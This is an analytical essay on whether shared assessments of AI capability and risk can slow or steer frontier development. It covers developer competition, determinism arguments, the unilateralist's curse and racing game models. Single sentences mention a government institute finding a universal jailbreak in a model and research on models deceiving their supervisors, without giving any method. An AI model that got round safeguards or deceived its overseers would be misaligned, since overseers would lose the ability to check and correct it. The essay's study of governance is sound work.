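# Can shared assessment steer AI development when many organisations drive it?

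## What shared assessment is and how it could change AI development

By late July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most capable AI systems had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the frontier of AI capability advances so that safety work can keep up, without necessarily stopping development. The statement says that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this across all the leading companies, and that each company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories have inside knowledge of the technology, but they also have a financial interest in it.

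If companies, governments and scientists agreed on the current state of AI and its risks, would the technology develop more slowly or in a different direction? Any company that held back would still leave the others free to continue.

A shared assessment is a judgement of AI's capabilities, risks or pace that several independent actors produce together or accept as a common basis for decisions. The International AI Safety Report is a prominent example. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, three of its writers, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, listed its backers as 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. A company's test of its own model becomes a shared assessment only if others accept the result. Such a judgement would have to influence a diffuse trajectory, a course of development that results from many organisations' separate choices and that none of them controls.

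Other fields give some reason to hope that shared assessment can steer AI development. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) considered shared scientific understanding necessary for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation risks, though not a guarantee of cooperation. They doubted that any single body could provide that understanding for AI, because a panel broad enough to win over most governments works slowly, and one that sticks to peer-reviewed research misses the newest data, which AI companies hold and guard.

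Much of the urgency comes from recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. An engineer who has one model write training code for the next is already using a mild form of it. In the full form, a model would design and train its successor without human involvement. According to the employees' statement, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

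### Who drives the frontier

Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini), all American, were taking turns as the leading AI developer in late 2026. All three released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Meta is some way behind them. The main Chinese developers are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (or Zhipu). Europe's best-known developer, the French company Mistral, works on a smaller scale. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia may put $10bn into Anthropic's IPO*, pointed out that the $10 billion the chip company Nvidia was considering investing in Anthropic exceeded Mistral's entire €3 billion funding round, Europe's largest in AI.

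The leading AI model rarely stays in front for long. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many standard tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for roughly a year after March 2023, and that the longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Jaeho Lee of Epoch counted 17 changes of first place since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. In some of those changes, a company overtook its own earlier model. Globaia, a website that charts the same index, counts 12 changes from one laboratory to another since GPT-4. In November 2026 the lead also changed on another index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, when Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according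 to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. On this record, a leader that paused alone for two months would probably lose first place.

Open-weight models come behind the leaders. Their developers have published the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter them. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example. In September, @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* summarised an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which found that the largest and most capable open-weight models were almost all Chinese. Amazon added an American one, Ergo, on 1 December.

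Estimates of how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones depend on who measures the gap. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back from the day a model's weights were released to the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched its score. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, makes a similar comparison for hacking skill alone. Epoch AI also publishes averages over longer periods, and Inc. Russia reported estimates from the US standards institute NIST and from Bloomberg Intelligence.

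| Comparison | Gap | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models behind closed ones | 4 months on average | Since January 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models behind US models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Since 2023, with data to about December 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro behind the proprietary frontier | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later | November to December 2026 | Raschka |
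| Amazon Ergo behind the proprietary frontier | 175 days at release | December 2026 | Raschka |
| Best open-weight model behind closed ones, cyber skills only | 6 to 7 months | Late 2026 | Barry |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the US frontier | About 8 months | April 2026 | NIST, via Inc. Russia |
| Best Chinese models behind US models, by test score | About 3% | Autumn 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, via Inc. Russia |

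Describing the gap as 3% or as eight months gives very different impressions of the same contest. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) notes that DeepSeek put its own V4 model three to six months behind the leaders, which is less than NIST's figure. Even a single index can support two estimates. Epoch's average lag of four months goes with a gap of eight index points, but Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points take nearly seven months. All the public figures may understate the lag because, as Raschka remarks, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

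The developers depend on a much smaller set of suppliers. Nvidia makes the most sought-after AI chips, and US export controls restrict what China can buy or rent. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, published by Tom's Hardware in late November, reported that tighter rules on chip rental and American companies' defences against distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) might widen China's lag to nine months. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's Ascend chips in response. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the volume of advanced chips and memory is still what limits China, whatever its advantages in electricity or engineers.

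Money comes from a few places too. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November raised a record sum of more than $107 billion, according to WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). That sum includes $26 billion of shares that seven technology companies had agreed to buy, and Financial Express' *Anthropic $1.4 trillion IPO* names Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft among the seven. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* estimates that Google's existing stake was worth about $187 billion and Amazon's about $150 billion at the price proposed before the listing. Two companies that train their own models are therefore also large shareholders in a competitor. Sovereign funds from Singapore and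 the UAE-backed investor MGX also hold shares, according to Singh's *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*. In China, a state fund of about $8 billion supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to RedMonk.

### What steering can mean

Steering AI development may mean any of four things, and evidence that one is possible is of little help in judging whether the others are.

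Stopping means that nobody trains models beyond some level. This requires the most from an assessment because one well-equipped holdout can undo it, even if that holdout isn't today's leader. A developer six months behind would reach the leader's stopping point in about six months if it kept up its speed, though it might not. Many observers believe that Chinese companies have learned a great deal by distilling American models, which several of the companies deny. If the observers are right, a halt in the US would slow China as well.

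Delaying means the same capabilities arrive later. Amodei, in an essay that Qian quotes, treated the American lead over China as the upper limit on delay, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if American ones slowed down by more than that. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible, which would also suit his company. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

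A third possibility is to change the order in which capabilities and safeguards arrive. In November 2026 OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to security customers it had approved. The model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, mainly to organisations that pass its verification. These restrictions give defenders a head start. If Barry's figure holds, they have roughly half a year before anyone can download a comparable model.

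Finally, developers could change how they build systems without changing their schedules. They might agree, for example, to keep a model's written reasoning readable to the people who supervise it. Methods can spread fast through this industry. By October 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, the developers of all major general-purpose models were using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to improve reasoning. But developers had a commercial reason to adopt that method, because it made the models better at their tasks, and they would not have the same reason to adopt a design choice that only made models safer.

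### Five routes from assessment to behaviour

Whatever its aim, shared assessment has to affect somebody's decisions, and it can easily be credited with changes that had other causes. In October 2026 Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late, according to Fitzgerald. Zhipu has allegedly postponed releases for lack of chips. Both could be mistaken for restraint. Nervous shareholders could cause similar slowdowns. Alphabet, Google's owner, lost nearly $500 billion of market value in a single day that month, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026).

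Shared assessment can affect AI development most directly by changing what a developer believes about its own risk. A developer might learn from an assessment that models like its own are more dangerous than it had thought, and add a month of testing for its own protection, whatever its rivals do. Evidence of this effect would include the developer's estimates of the danger before and after the assessment, and a change in its conduct while competitors carried on as usual. Qian gives a reason to doubt that assessments have this effect. Evaluations have put Chinese models behind American ones all year, yet the belief that China is catching up or winning persists. "Numbers are useful, but they don't drive decisions," Qian writes. That case concerns beliefs about a rival's strength, so it applies only partly to a company's beliefs about its own product.

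An assessment can also influence people who already believe it, by creating common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. If ten engineers each receive a private memo about a faulty valve, they all know about the fault, but they don't know whether the others do. If the manager reads the memo aloud to all ten together, the fault becomes common knowledge. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the July statement because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

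Whether shared assessment helps depends on what the developers want. Suppose two companies could each test a new model for another month before release. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if each does better by releasing at once whatever the other does, though both would rather both wait than both release at once. Learning that the other company is also worried then gives neither a reason to wait. They are in an assurance game if each prefers to wait as long as it is confident enough that the other will. Public agreement about the danger may then give them that confidence. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented on the statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which would be true in the prisoner's dilemma and also in an assurance game where confidence is low. If people who had privately held a view for some time changed their behaviour soon after it became public, that would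 be evidence that making it public had an effect.

People who agree about a danger still have to agree on when to act. A shared assessment can supply a capability threshold, a stated level of model ability at which a developer or regulator must require stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI proposed a possible measure in November 2026, as the commentator Zvi reported in *AI #196*. It published the perplexity of its models over time (how badly a model predicts unseen text or code, so lower is better), asked other companies to do the same, and suggested using the figure to pace development. This approach will have worked if several developers adopt the same threshold and at least one of them holds back on reaching it when it could have continued. Existing scorecards are a shaky basis for such a threshold. Artificial Analysis, for example, changed its method this autumn, and Chinese models fell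 slightly further behind on the tests it added.

Promises to hold back also need checking. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found a universal jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI claimed to have fixed the problem. Transformer reported that the institute could not properly test the final version, and OpenAI had no obligation to heed its findings. For this route to count as working, an outside assessor would have to test the system customers actually use and be able to report a breach, and a rival would have to keep its own promise because it trusted the report.

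The remaining route is through governments, which can use a shared finding as grounds for law. Speed is a difficulty. At the UN's climate panel, scientists write a long report and member governments approve its summary line by line, a process that typically takes five to seven years, according to Pouget and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues found even one report a year too slow for AI and began publishing updates in between. Crediting an assessment with a law's effects would require evidence that legislators or negotiators relied on it and that companies changed course because of the resulting rule, as well as some reason to think the rule would not have been made without it.

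## Arguments that progress made by many actors is hard to steer

None of these routes would matter if AI were going to develop in much the same way whatever anyone believed about it. The view that technology follows its own course and societies adapt to it is called technological determinism. Five arguments from sociology, philosophy and political science point towards this view, but they differ in how much they would rule out. Pacing requires only a delay, and it's harder to show that nobody can delay a technology for two years than that nobody can prevent it forever.

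### Independent invention

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus, which Newton and Leibniz each worked out. They explained this pattern by arguing that any large population contains enough people able to invent things, and that an invention comes within reach once the culture has the parts needed to make it. On their account, somebody will then put the parts together, so the loss of any one inventor makes little difference.

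Merton (1961) went further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, arguing that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, so a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century physicist, left much of his work unpublished, but *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts Merton's point that other people made the same discoveries anyway. The idea of multiples had itself occurred to people repeatedly, and Merton (1963) counted Marxists, anti-Marxists, lawyers and engineers among those who had drawn attention to it.

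If AI is like this, a developer that holds back delays progress only until the next one catches up. Suppose developer A leads, B is one month behind, C two months and D seven, and each keeps its current pace unless it pauses. If A alone stops for a year, B reaches the level of A's next model one month later than A would have. If A, B and C all stop for a year, D gets there seven months late. Pausing for longer than the lag of the closest developer that carries on adds no further delay. So an agreement among the leaders can delay progress far more than restraint by one of them, provided that everyone outside it is some way behind.

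The best reply to Merton is that his pattern doesn't establish how long it takes for a discovery to be made again. Cavendish's work is again an example. He found in the early 1770s that electric force falls with the square of distance, and Coulomb published the same law about 12 years later, in 1785. In 1781 Cavendish found the relation between voltage and current that Ohm published 46 years later, in 1827. In AI the gap is probably short, because many well-funded teams are working on the same problem and hire from one another. But that depends on how crowded the field is, which could change.

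It is also hard to see what evidence could count against the claim that all discoveries are multiples in principle. When a discovery has only one author, a defender can always say that publication stopped the others from finishing.

The boldest recent restatement of this argument is *The future of AI is already written*, by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), writing for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all jobs. They claim that whatever people choose, much the same technologies will appear, by much the same methods and "in roughly the same order". Their first evidence is simultaneous invention. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed telephone papers at the patent office on the same day in 1876, and Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other. Their second is convergence between societies that had no contact.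 When Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, both sides had irrigation, tax bureaucracies, street grids and standing armies.

Drago, who co-founded the company Workshop Labs and would like developers to build AI that assists workers, answered them point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He points out that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, although they built long, level roads and had porters who could have pushed carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of draught animals, but Drago replies that a wheelbarrow doesn't need one.

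This disagreement is mostly about whether societies end up with the same technologies, and neither side has much evidence about the order in which they develop them. Two men built jet engines in the same spring, but that isn't evidence about whether jet engines had to precede radar. Even on timing, one example from Barnett and colleagues suggests the date could have varied. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. Two years is short in the history of technology, but it is longer than any of the gaps between AI developers that now worry governments.

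### The completion conjecture

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, stated the long-run version of determinism more carefully. His technological completion conjecture, in *Superintelligence* (2014), is that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological efforts do not effectively cease. The conjecture is appealing because, with enough time and effort, somebody will eventually try each promising route. The definition in EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* omits the words "important basic" and covers every capability that the laws of physics allow. This much stronger claim is less plausible, because people may never build a machine that is possible but of no use to anyone.

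The conjecture would still be true if a capability arrived after 300 years instead of three, so it can't show that delay is futile. It also concerns capabilities rather than specific technologies, and different technologies can provide the same capability. For example, airships and aeroplanes could both carry people across the Atlantic in a day. Someone who accepts the conjecture can therefore still hope that the AI that eventually does most scientific research will be a kind that people can supervise.

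The words "effectively cease" in the conjecture's condition set a high standard, because a halt in one country or for one decade would not meet it. A permanent worldwide ban on one line of research might keep that capability out of reach, but nothing close to such a ban is now on offer. If the conjecture is true, it is a serious obstacle to permanent prevention.

Bostrom still saw a point in steering, because he thought it could matter a great deal when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. He recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies, especially those that could destroy civilisation, and speeding up the ones that protect against them. The aim is to influence the order in which technologies arrive, on the assumption that all the useful ones will arrive eventually.

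### Competition between adopters

Some determinists base their argument more on what happens to societies that refuse an invention than on inventors. Bostrom (2009) writes in *The Future of Humanity* that in the past, when one country adopted policies that stopped growth, development continued elsewhere until other countries were strong enough to invade it or force it to reform. Tokugawa Japan, for example, was at peace and closed to most foreigners, so it could let its gun-making stagnate for about two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853.

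The political scientist Allan Dafoe developed this idea into a theory in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) and named it military-economic adaptationism. Societies differ in the technologies they use and in how they organise themselves around them, and some combinations bring more wealth or military power than others. Where competition is severe, groups with weaker combinations either copy the winners or lose territory, markets or independence. The surviving societies therefore tend towards the combinations that bring power, even if nobody wanted that outcome and many people tried to avoid it. The mechanism resembles natural selection, and Dafoe treats it as a special case of a wider theory of selection among technologies and institutions.

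According to Dafoe, whether this holds depends mainly on the scale of analysis. Historians who study one laboratory or ministry over a few years are often right to describe technology as the product of particular people's choices. Over centuries and across continents, individual choices tend to cancel out and the effect of competition is easier to see. Competition also has to be strong enough to put those who abstain at a serious disadvantage. A state with no near rival, for example, could neglect a useful weapon for decades.

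Competition between AI developers is fierce and works in months instead of generations, so selection may be unusually fast. But competition rewards whatever is profitable under the rules in force, and liability law, export licences and insurers' demands all change what is profitable. Selection also restrains a developer only from harm that soon hurts the developer itself. A company whose model deletes its customers' files will lose those customers, but competition alone gives it no reason to avoid harm that falls on strangers five years later. Dafoe's argument therefore counts much more against voluntary restraint by a single company than against rules that bind all the competitors in a market.

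Barnett and colleagues make a similar claim about history, that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but could not stop Protestantism from growing. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the American campaign against strong encryption collapsed within five years. They argue that nuclear power and human cloning are only apparent exceptions, because nuclear power had cheap substitutes and cloning would take decades or longer to give anyone an advantage.

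Drago objects that this makes the theory impossible to refute, since any technology that people gave up can be reclassified as one that was never decisive. His objection weakens the theory's account of the past more than its forecast. One could set a test for decisiveness in advance, such as how much a technology would raise a country's output within ten years, and advanced AI would probably score high.

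He also notices that the essay ends with a recruitment notice. If full automation is inevitable, why hire people to bring it about? Barnett and colleagues have an answer, because they hold that the one real choice is whether to hasten automation or to wait for others to start it. The answer is consistent, but it comes at a price. If a small company can bring automation forward by hiring software engineers, then the timing depends on human decisions, and other decisions could push it back. In the same essay they allow that delay or regulation may be possible. (They also have a commercial interest in being believed, although Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, gives his impression that they held similar views well before they started the company.)

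The mechanism also fails without an outside competitor, as Bostrom pointed out in 2009. In a world with a single highest authority, which he called a singleton, nobody would be left to punish the laggard. He described a long trend from tribes to nations and on to bodies such as the European Union. A singleton might never come about and would bring its own dangers. An agreement is far weaker, but it could have part of the same effect, because it removes competition on the matters it covers among the parties that keep it.

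### Collingridge's dilemma

Even if people can control a technology in principle, they have to know what to control while they still can. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that they rarely do. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its harmful effects well enough to justify changing it. By the time the effects are plain, factories, jobs, habits and other technologies depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars would be the dust they raised from unsurfaced roads.

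Collingridge thought that forecasting would always disappoint, so he advised decision-makers to prefer technologies that stay easy to correct, namely those with short lead times, low fixed costs and alternatives that remain available. A shared assessment addresses the other half of the problem. It is meant to provide the knowledge earlier, while change is still easy.

AI is an unusual case of the dilemma because individual models hardly become entrenched, and a customer can often switch to a rival's model within days. Everything around the models is more lasting, including data centres, share prices and offices that have stopped hiring junior staff. Drago worries about this kind of lock-in. He argues that tools that help workers have a large market while ordinary people still have wages to spend, but that once enough people have lost their jobs, such tools could end up like nuclear power,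 which was once feasible and is now too expensive compared with its alternatives. Open-weight models are even harder to correct, since no developer can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

Collingridge's dilemma assumes that people learn about a technology's effects late, but how late depends partly on how hard they look. Testing a model before release can reveal in a week what might otherwise take a year of use to discover. Tests will still miss effects that arise only when many people use the technology at once, such as those on schools or on trust in evidence. Collingridge's pessimism seems about right for these effects, but overdone for a dangerous skill that a single model either has or lacks.

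### The unilateralist's curse

Many actors can produce a bad result even when they all mean well and want the same thing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, considers cases where several actors can each take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of whether the step would do more good than harm, and acts if the estimate is positive. Since the step happens if even one of them acts, the outcome depends on the most optimistic actor, who is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

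Suppose ten developers are considering a training run that is in fact dangerous, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge it correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. With three developers, it would be about 27%. For ten developers to pose only the 10% risk that one would pose alone, each would have to cut its error rate to about 1%.

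These figures assume that the developers judge independently. Real developers don't, because they read the same papers and run many of the same tests. Suppose that half the time all ten rely on the same evidence and reach the same verdict, and the rest of the time they judge independently, with each developer's error rate still at 10%. The chance that at least one goes ahead falls to 38%. If they always share one verdict, the chance is 10%, the same as for a single developer.

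A shared decision rule also changes the result. The group might agree that nobody goes ahead until two developers, three developers or a majority judge the run safe. The table gives the chance that the dangerous run takes place.

| Developers who must judge the run safe | Independent judgements | Same verdict half the time | Always the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| Two | 26% | 18% | 10% |
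| Three | 7% | 8.5% | 10% |
| Six | 0.015% | 5% | 10% |

Shared judgement makes the group much safer when it has no common decision rule, but less safe under a majority rule. Voting helps when people make different errors, and people who have all read one report tend to repeat its mistakes. The most useful assessment would therefore collect separate judgements first, then pool them and apply a common rule to the result. Assessment could also reduce the error rate. If ten developers adopt a joint verdict that is wrong only 3% of the time, the risk is 3% under any of these rules.

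Bostrom and his co-authors propose similar remedies. Actors can talk before they decide. If they can't, each can reason that its own choice makes a difference only if the others have held back, and that their restraint is evidence against acting. Or each actor can follow the principle of conformity, which means deferring to what the group as a whole would decide, even when that actor privately disagrees.

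Caution can also block safe runs. If the run is safe and each developer has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, a rule that all ten must approve would block it 65% of the time. This is the reverse of the curse, and it affects any group in which each member has a veto.

The argument also applies only to accidents that happen when people who want the same thing misjudge the facts. Better information wouldn't necessarily stop a developer that knows the run is dangerous and goes ahead because it expects to profit.

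### Delay, lock-in and the order of technologies

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts challenged the general mood of resignation. She argued that societies often leave valuable technologies undeveloped or develop them slowly, and her many examples included human cloning, gene drives and geoengineering. She also questioned whether AI developers are in a race that each would want to win. If a system is likely to kill everyone, including its builders, there is no benefit in building it first, and a developer who believes this has a selfish reason to stop.

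In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that anyone who judges from the familiar record will underestimate how often restraint has worked, because histories of technology mostly cover things that exist, and projects that were considered and dropped leave few traces. That seems right, though it's hard to say how large the underestimate is. Many abandoned technologies were unprofitable, had good substitutes or didn't work. A case should count as evidence about AI only if somebody wanted the technology badly, could have built it and still didn't. There are fewer of those, and most offered their developers smaller and slower rewards than AI does. However, a technology's profitability can change. Public disgust and the prospect of a ban have removed much of the commercial appeal that human cloning might have had.

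Path dependence is another reason to doubt that technology could have developed in only one way. In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur analysed a contest between two technologies, each of which becomes more useful as more people adopt it. If a buyer prefers technology A by ten points, and every earlier adopter adds one point to the technology they chose, the buyer will choose A unless B is more than ten adopters ahead. Once B has that lead, even people who prefer A choose B, and B's lead keeps growing. If buyers who prefer A and buyers who prefer B arrive in random order, a few chance early choices can settle the outcome for good, and the winner need not be the better technology. The model also implies that intervention gets harder with every adopter, as Collingridge feared.

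AI's own history includes early choices of this kind. Drago mentions that Google published its transformer paper (the design behind today's language models) although keeping it secret might have paid better. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return. He writes that it later released ChatGPT although most people inside the company did not expect it to succeed. He concludes that such decisions brought general AI decades closer, which nobody can verify. But in all his examples, the choices sped AI up. One organisation can speed up everyone else by publishing a method or proving that a market exists, but it has no comparable way to slow them down. So there is stronger evidence that individual choices can speed up AI than that they can slow it down.

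*Human agency at stake*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, examines the related claim that history follows a power law, in which a few acts matter far more than the rest. It points out that someone who accepts this could end up crediting the course of history to the will and wisdom of the individuals in power. The essay holds that automation is inevitable, but that this inevitability isn't what curtails human agency. If the power-law claim is true of AI, a shared assessment would have to persuade a small number of executives and heads of government, and broad agreement among scientists would matter mainly as a way to reach them.

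Concentration is also the clearest difference between AI and the inventions on Ogburn and Thomas's list. Newton and Leibniz needed little more than paper to develop calculus, while a frontier model needs vast numbers of advanced chips. Nearly all of these chips pass through a few firms, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Skilled people are scarce as well. Drago reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, was turned down and reportedly had to add half a billion more. Whoever controls the chips can delay AI in a way that nobody could delay calculus. This power weakens over time because better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level, and because a country cut off from the chips has a strong reason to learn to make its own.

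A delay helps only if somebody uses the time. Suppose that models will be able to run serious cyberattacks in 12 months and that adequate defences will take 18, leaving six months of exposure. If all the leading developers slow down by four months while work on defences continues, the exposure falls to two months. Doubling the effort on defences might achieve the same without slowing anyone. This is differential technological development in its simplest form, and the capability still arrives, as the completion conjecture requires. Drago writes that "you do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields." His main historical example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with coal on price.

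In AI, dangerous and protective capabilities often come from the same work. A model that can find flaws in a browser for its maker can also find them for a thief. Researchers who study how advanced models deceive their supervisors need advanced models to study. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called such links technology couplings and warned that speeding up one technology can bring on another that nobody wanted. Where the coupling is tight, slowing the dangerous work also slows the protective work, so the four months in the example would add less than four months of protective progress. Protective work that is only loosely coupled, such as patching old software or guarding a developer's servers against theft, can continue at full speed while frontier development is delayed.

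## What game models say about sharing information in a race

Developers will slow down together only if each expects to do better that way than by racing. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this is the case. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to slow down or race. The payoffs below are invented and are the same for both developers.

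| A developer's choice | Payoff if its rival slows | Payoff if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game. If a developer thinks its rival will slow with probability p, slowing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2. Slowing is better only if p is above 2/3. A developer that is 60% sure its rival will slow will therefore race, although both would be better off slowing.

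More rivals make this harder. Suppose there are five, each decides independently, and slowing has a payoff of 4 only if all five slow. To be 2/3 sure that all five will slow, the developer needs to be about 92% sure of each, because 0.92 to the fifth power is about 2/3. If it is only 90% sure of each, the chance that all five slow is 59%, and it races.

Now suppose the payoff for racing while the rival slows is 5 instead of 3. A developer then gets 5 from racing and 4 from slowing if its rival slows, and 2 from racing and 0 from slowing if its rival races. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, so a developer will race even if it is certain that its rival will slow.

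In the assurance game, an assessment has to change what developers believe about one another, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it has to change what they believe they would get by winning. Suppose it convinces both developers that racing has a 25% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. Racing alone is then worth 3.75, which is less than joint restraint is worth. This turns the dilemma into an assurance game, but each developer must be about 86% confident that the other will hold back before restraint becomes the better choice. If the chance of disaster is 40%, about 55% confidence is enough. If the chance of disaster is below 20%, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

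Writers on AI disagree about which game the developers are playing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. That formula has no term for a disaster that harms both, so a country that pauses alone always appears to lose. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing raises the risk for everyone and makes the opponent more likely to race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could still lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. The result in that model depends heavily on how much the winner gains over the loser.

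Some company leaders have described their position as an assurance game. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would favour a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so", and Amodei agreed. These answers did not commit either of them to pausing, and Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

### Information about rivals' capabilities

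An assessment can reveal how strong each competitor is. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016) that this knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value from 0 to a maximum μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

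A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which is decisive if μ is 0.5 but matters much less if μ is 10.

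Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, s. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety.

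If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk because they have little hope of winning otherwise. If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so it can be more careful when it is further ahead.

For two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

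| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | No knowledge | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

In every row, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capabilities. Publishing capabilities that teams had known only privately usually increases the risk, but reduces it when enmity is moderate and skill matters little. When capabilities are private, the winner takes large risks only if every team is weak, because otherwise a strong team would have won. When they are public, the winner takes large risks whenever the top two teams are close in capability, even if both are strong.

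Extra competitors usually increase the risk. With e = 1, μ = 2 and public capabilities, going from two teams to five raises it from 42% to 67%. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because five teams are rarely all weak.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The team with the best score wins for certain, however small its lead. Teams choose their precautions once, without making agreements or reacting to one another. They all know exactly how much danger each cut in safety adds, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The safest condition is also hard to reproduce, because a company that tests its models every day can't avoid learning how good they are. (In 2013 the authors thought AI research was close to that condition, since nobody knew how hard the problem was.)

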